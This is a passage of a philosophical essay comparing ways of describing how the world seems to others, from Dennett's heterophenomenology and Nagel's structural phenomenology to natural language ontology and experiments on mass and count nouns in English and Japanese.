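Dennett proposes a method that neither trusts people's reports nor rejects them. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) calls it heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology of another person instead of oneself. The researcher starts with the sounds a subject makes, interprets them as reports, questions and so on, and works out from them what the subject believes about her own experience. The result is a catalogue of how the world seems to that subject, and the researcher doesn't assume that any of it is true. If the subject says that the building is on fire, for example, the researcher records only that she believes it is.

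The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that a theory of consciousness has to account for experiences, not just for people's judgements about them. Dennett replies by asking how experiences and judgements could differ. If a person has experiences she doesn't believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to the researcher. If she believes in experiences she doesn't have, the researcher needs to explain the belief, because there is no experience to explain.

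Experiments on masked priming show how the method works. The experimenter flashes a word, quickly covers it with a blank or patterned rectangle, and asks the subject to complete a word beginning with "fri". People are more likely to write "fright" after "scared" and "frigid" after "cold", yet they sincerely say that they saw no word before the rectangle. They may have seen it consciously and forgotten it at once, or they may have taken in the information without being conscious of it. They can't tell which, so the researcher includes no word in the catalogue of how things seemed to them and leaves the choice between the explanations to a later theory.

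A naive metaphysics is also an account of how things seem, and it doesn't have to be true of the furniture. But a heterophenomenologist records what the woman in the room believes about her experience, so he could accurately describe the naive metaphysics of her thought and still learn little about her vision.

### Is neutrality a looser standard?

Goldman objected that psychologists aren't as neutral as Dennett claims, since they rely a good deal on what subjects tell them about their experience. Dennett answers with research on mental imagery by Roger Shepard and his students, who showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they did this by turning one of the figures in their mind. The further they would have had to turn it, the longer they took to answer, with every sixty degrees adding about a second. Dennett points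 out that psychologists wouldn't have needed such experiments if they had believed the reports. Even the timings didn't settle the matter, because critics such as Pylyshyn soon proposed other explanations for them.

David Chalmers prefers what Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, in which researchers accept reports as a guide to experience unless they have a specific reason to doubt them. *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* defends this approach as common practice in psychology and as common sense. Dennett challenged its supporters to name an experiment that it permits and heterophenomenology forbids. Chalmers concedes that both approaches can accommodate the same experiments, but says they differ over how to interpret the results.

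That difference matters for naive metaphysics. A critical phenomenologist can take "it looks like two things" as evidence of how the room looks to the woman, while a heterophenomenologist takes it as evidence of what she believes about how it looks. Critical phenomenology is closer to what Casati's phrase suggests, because it lets researchers conclude more from a report. Dennett thinks of his method, heterophenomenology, as ordinary science applied to people who can talk. It has researchers try to establish less, without changing their standards.

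Neither approach makes reports more stable. In Latham and colleagues' first experiment on time, some participants agreed both that they could feel time passing and that they could not. Dennett gives subjects complete authority over how things seem to them, but these participants didn't give one consistent account of how time seems.

Interpretation is also difficult, because the interpreter has to decide what a subject's words are about. This is true even if, as Dennett says, interpretation is like reading a novel, where questions of truth don't arise, and presupposes only a subject capable of meaningful communication. A follower of Quine could read "I see two tables" as a remark about undetached table parts and record that in the catalogue just as neutrally.

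Heterophenomenology also requires a subject who communicates. Dennett ranks methods by how seriously they can take subjectivity. Experiments on anaesthetised animals rank lowest, followed by experiments on awake animals, and then by experiments that treat people much like laboratory rats, training them with small rewards and explaining very little. Experiments in which people talk to the researcher and make suggestions rank highest, and Dennett sees much hope only in these. He accepts button presses as reports, but only because the experimenter and the subject can use ordinary speech to agree on what the buttons mean. The monkeys that touched a white square when they apparently saw no flash had learned to do so from rewards, without any such agreement.

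The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* reports that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls verbal report the gold standard of evidence about consciousness. Critics of research on animal consciousness say that nothing equivalent is available for animals. A researcher could attribute beliefs to a chimpanzee based on its behaviour, as Dennett would, but she would then be taking the intentional stance towards it, not recording its reports.

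Evan Thompson argued that one person can empathise with another's sensations only if their bodies are similar. Dennett doubts that researchers have to resemble the people they study. He asks whether slender researchers are then unable to study the experience of obese people, and proposes to find out by comparing their results with those of obese researchers. This is a fair test of Casati's limit on empathy as long as both sorts of researcher exist, but it can't be run for chimpanzees, because there is no chimpanzee's account to compare with a human psychologist's.

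### Describing only the structure

Nagel used the bat to show how little imagination can tell us, but at the end of the same paper he proposed an "objective phenomenology not dependent on empathy or the imagination". It would describe experiences in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He suggested starting by trying to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use, but that it might be possible to describe the structure of perception. He expected any such description to leave something out.

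In a 2024 commentary, Nagel complained that Carolyn Ristau had wrongly attributed to him the view that a bat's experience is completely unknowable. He regards the discoveries she describes, by Donald Griffin and others, as exactly the kind he had hoped for. In the same discussion, Simmons, who has studied echolocation since graduate school, writes that bats don't seem to turn their calls and echoes entirely into a spatial display like that of vision. The timing of the bat's neural responses still affects what it perceives. Someone who imagined sonar as eyesight in the dark would miss this, but could understand it by reading about it.

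Lee, in *Objective Phenomenology*, tries to show that some descriptions of experience are available to everyone. He calls a fact objective if it can be understood from any point of view, and defines a point of view as a set of capacities for having experiences. Most facts about what an experience is like fail this test. For example, understanding what pain feels like requires the capacity to feel pain or something close to it.

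Structural facts about experience pass this test. A structural fact is a fact that something is an experience organised in a certain way, described with concepts such as number, part and magnitude. It leaves out qualities such as redness or painfulness. Understanding such a fact requires the concept of experience and the relevant structural concepts. Any creature that has experiences has the experiential capacities needed to acquire the concept of experience, even if it isn't intelligent enough to do so. Lee argues that the structural concepts are available from every point of view because we need them to understand mathematics and physics, which are standard examples of objective knowledge. People can also understand a structure without having had an experience with that structure. For example, they can understand the idea of a space with a trillion dimensions, although their own experience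 may contain nothing of the kind.

Lee's main example is colour. Researchers represent the colours people experience as points in a three-dimensional space of hue, saturation and brightness, where similar colours lie close together. Suppose we learned that aliens have one kind of experience that fits a space of exactly this form, and another kind that needs seven dimensions. We would know that the first varies in the same pattern as our colour experience and that the second can vary in more ways, though we still wouldn't know what either kind was like in itself.

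Casati's definition of a whole object suits this approach well. A whole object is all in one piece and isn't part of a larger piece, and we need only the concepts of a part and a connected path to say so. We can therefore understand the claim that a bat's sonar presents exactly two whole objects in the dark room without imagining what sonar is like. The difference between "another cat" and "the same cat again" may also be structural. It concerns whether a creature's present experience is linked to an earlier one in a way that an experience of a new cat would not be.

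However, an experience and the things it presents can be organised differently. The woman's view of one table has a left half and a right half, but it isn't a view of two things. If a bat's experience had two separate parts, they might present two tables, or hardness in two places. We could therefore learn the bat's naive metaphysics from a structural description of its experience only if the description also covered how the experience presents the world.

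Understanding such a description also doesn't tell us whether it is true. Lee imagines a creature that we know to be conscious and about which we know every physical fact. One hypothesis is that its experiences vary in only one dimension and have no parts, and another is that they vary in ten dimensions and have many parts. Lee argues that our knowledge of the creature's body and behaviour would not logically settle which hypothesis is right, although it might make one more plausible. He expects researchers to choose between them by looking for the best explanation of the creature's behaviour, developing principles that connect physical facts with experience, and combining first-person with third-person methods.

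For example, an experimenter could reward a chick for pecking at one shade of orange, count how often it pecks at other shades, and use the results to build a space of chick colours. The space would show which shades the chick treats alike. The experimenter would still have to argue that it shows how the shades look to the chick, which is another version of the step from behaviour to content that Casati questions.

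Unlike Kanizsa's and Dennett's methods, Nagel's can thus be applied to a mind that makes no reports, but it gives much less certainty. Anyone can check Kanizsa's triangle by looking at the drawing, or a heterophenomenologist's catalogue by listening to a recording of the interview, but a claim about the structure of a bat's experience is always an inference. Such a claim is still better than "the bat sees two tables", because an experimenter would then look for evidence about number, connection and sameness rather than evidence that bats have the idea of a table.

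### What people talk as if there is

Casati's remaining option is to trust ordinary wording. In 1986 the linguist Emmon Bach described natural language metaphysics, the study of what people talk as if there is, leaving aside what there actually is. The philosopher and linguist Friederike Moltmann calls this subject natural language ontology and regards it as part of descriptive metaphysics.

Moltmann looks for a language's ontology in what its sentences presuppose, not in what speakers say exists. A philosopher may insist in a seminar that there are no events, then remark that the seminar was too long and should have taken place upstairs. The remark presupposes that the seminar has a length and a location, whatever the philosopher believes about events.

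This approach avoids one of Casati's worries about surface wording. When the woman says that there is a dent in the table, a linguist doesn't have to decide whether she really believes in dents, because he is asking what counts as a thing in her language. But Casati's sentence about the present king of France is still a problem, because it denies what its opening phrase normally presupposes. The linguist has to explain why the phrase doesn't carry that presupposition here, so he can't take every phrase at face value.

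In other cases the surface of a sentence seems to show too little. Casati and Varzi (2008), in *Event Concepts*, discuss an example using an argument of Davidson's. If Sebastian kissed Lisa on the cheek, it follows that Sebastian kissed Lisa. Standard logic has trouble explaining why, because it treats the first sentence as stating a relation between three things (Sebastian, Lisa and a cheek) and the second as stating a different, unconnected relation between two. Davidson instead read the first sentence as saying that there was a kiss between Sebastian and Lisa and that it was on her cheek. Dropping the last part gives the second sentence. Neither sentence contains a noun for the kiss, so someone who goes by surface form will find two people and a cheek in the first sentence, but not the event that Davidson used to explain the inference.

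Casati and Varzi warn against identifying this event with what ordinary people think of as an event. It belongs to a theory of meaning, where it may be no more than the value of a variable, and they see no reason to expect the two to have much in common. They also doubt that the ordinary idea is consistent. Sebastian's stroll took place in Bologna last Sunday, so it can't happen again. But people also say that he takes the same walk every Sunday. If we take both remarks at face value, a walk both can and can't recur.

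In *From Language to Ontology* (2007), Varzi also discusses the traps in moving from how people talk to claims about what there is. Paraphrase is a good example. "There is a hole in the cheese" appears to commit the speaker to holes, whereas "The cheese is perforated" appears to commit her only to cheese. If the two sentences mean the same, we could take the second to show what she really meant by the first, but we could equally well take the first to show a hidden commitment in the second, as the philosopher William Alston pointed out in 1958. To choose between these readings, we must already have a view about holes, or about whether she believes in them.

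Casati and Varzi faced this choice in their 1994 book about holes, where they considered theories ranging from the view that there are perforated objects but no holes to the view that holes are real. Casati told Giardino that he would now write a very different book, in which he would try to discover the mental representations that allow people to deal with objects that have holes.

### Rice, lentils and furniture

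In *Descriptive Metaphysics, Natural Language Metaphysics, Sapir-Whorf, and All That Stuff* (2010), Francis Jeffry Pelletier uses the difference between mass and count nouns to examine how language relates to metaphysics. Count nouns such as "table" take plurals and numerals, while mass nouns such as "gold" normally take neither, and we ask how much gold there is, not how many. This looks like Strawson's distinction between things and features. If English speakers used count nouns for whatever they took to be things and mass nouns for everything else, we could learn a lot about their naive metaphysics by checking which nouns are count and which are mass.

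But the match is poor. "Rice" is a mass noun and "lentils" is a plural count noun, although a bowl of one is much like a bowl of the other. English "hair" is a mass noun when it means the hair on someone's head, but the Italian word for it, *capelli*, is plural. And the woman with the two tables can also say that there is some furniture in the room, using a mass noun for the same pieces of wood she described with a count noun.

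David Barner and Jesse Snedeker tested how people understand such words in *Quantity Judgments and Individuation* (2005). They asked people which of two characters had more of something when one had a few large items or portions and the other had a larger number of small ones. For a substance such as toothpaste, people went by the total amount. For shoes and furniture they went by number, even though "furniture" is a mass noun like "toothpaste". They evidently thought of furniture as separate things.

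A linguist can reply that whether a noun is count or mass is only part of the evidence. English speakers call furniture small when each piece is small, but they don't talk about small toothpaste. A more thorough study of the wording therefore fits the judgements about quantity. This counts in favour of natural language ontology, but a researcher who took the grammar of "furniture" at face value would still have been wrong about the people who use the word.

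### A whisk, a lump of wax and some sand

Japanese does not divide nouns grammatically into mass and count as English does. Speakers count objects with classifiers, as in Quine's example of the five oxen. Quine thought that English-speaking children learn the difference between objects and stuff from the grammar of mass and count nouns. If he was right, Japanese-speaking children should not draw the distinction in the same way.

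Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner tested this in *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning* (1997). They taught invented nouns to English and Japanese speakers aged two, two and a half, and four, and to adults. In English they avoided phrases such as "a dax" and "some dax", which would have shown whether the noun was count or mass. Each participant learned a name for one item, then chose whether the name also applied to an item with the same shape but a different material or to one with the same material but a different shape. A child who guessed would pick each about 50% of the time.

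| What the experimenter named | What English-speaking children tended to choose | What Japanese-speaking children tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A complex object, such as a wooden whisk | Same shape | Same shape |
| A simple object, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax | Same shape | No clear preference |
| A substance, such as sand in an S-shape | No clear preference | Same material |

Even the two-year-olds in both groups treated the whisk differently from the sand. Children therefore don't need the English grammar of mass and count nouns to distinguish objects from substances, which counts against Quine. But the groups differed over the wax. Imai and Gentner suggest that all children distinguish individual things from other kinds of entity, and that the language they are learning affects which things they treat as individuals.

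Another explanation is that the groups may see the wax in the same way. In *Of Substance* (2009), Peggy Li, Yarrow Dunham and Susan Carey found the same sort of difference between languages in five experiments, including between speakers of English and Mandarin. The difference did not appear in a sixth experiment, in which participants judged the items without having to interpret a noun. Li and colleagues conclude that English speakers assume an unfamiliar noun is probably a count noun, because so many English nouns are. They expect the word to name a kind of object, but this doesn't mean they see the wax as more of an object than Japanese speakers do.

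If Li and colleagues are right, people's understanding of a new word can differ while their view of the thing it names stays the same. Natural language ontology can describe how people understand the word without being a guide to how they view the thing. Its proper subject is a community's shared language. A speaker inherits that language's nouns and grammar from other people and may have no opinion on why "rice" is a mass noun and "lentils" is not.

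A baby or a chimpanzee that uses no language has no wording to take at face value. Teaching an animal a few symbols would help very little. *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs* suggests that an animal could use a symbol to report a mental state, but accepts that such reports are limited to single words. A chimpanzee that touched a symbol for "banana" would not have told us whether it meant a banana, more banana or the same banana again, because English uses extra words to express those differences. A psychologist can supply those words when she describes what the chimpanzee wants, but the sentence and its presuppositions are then hers rather than the chimpanzee's.
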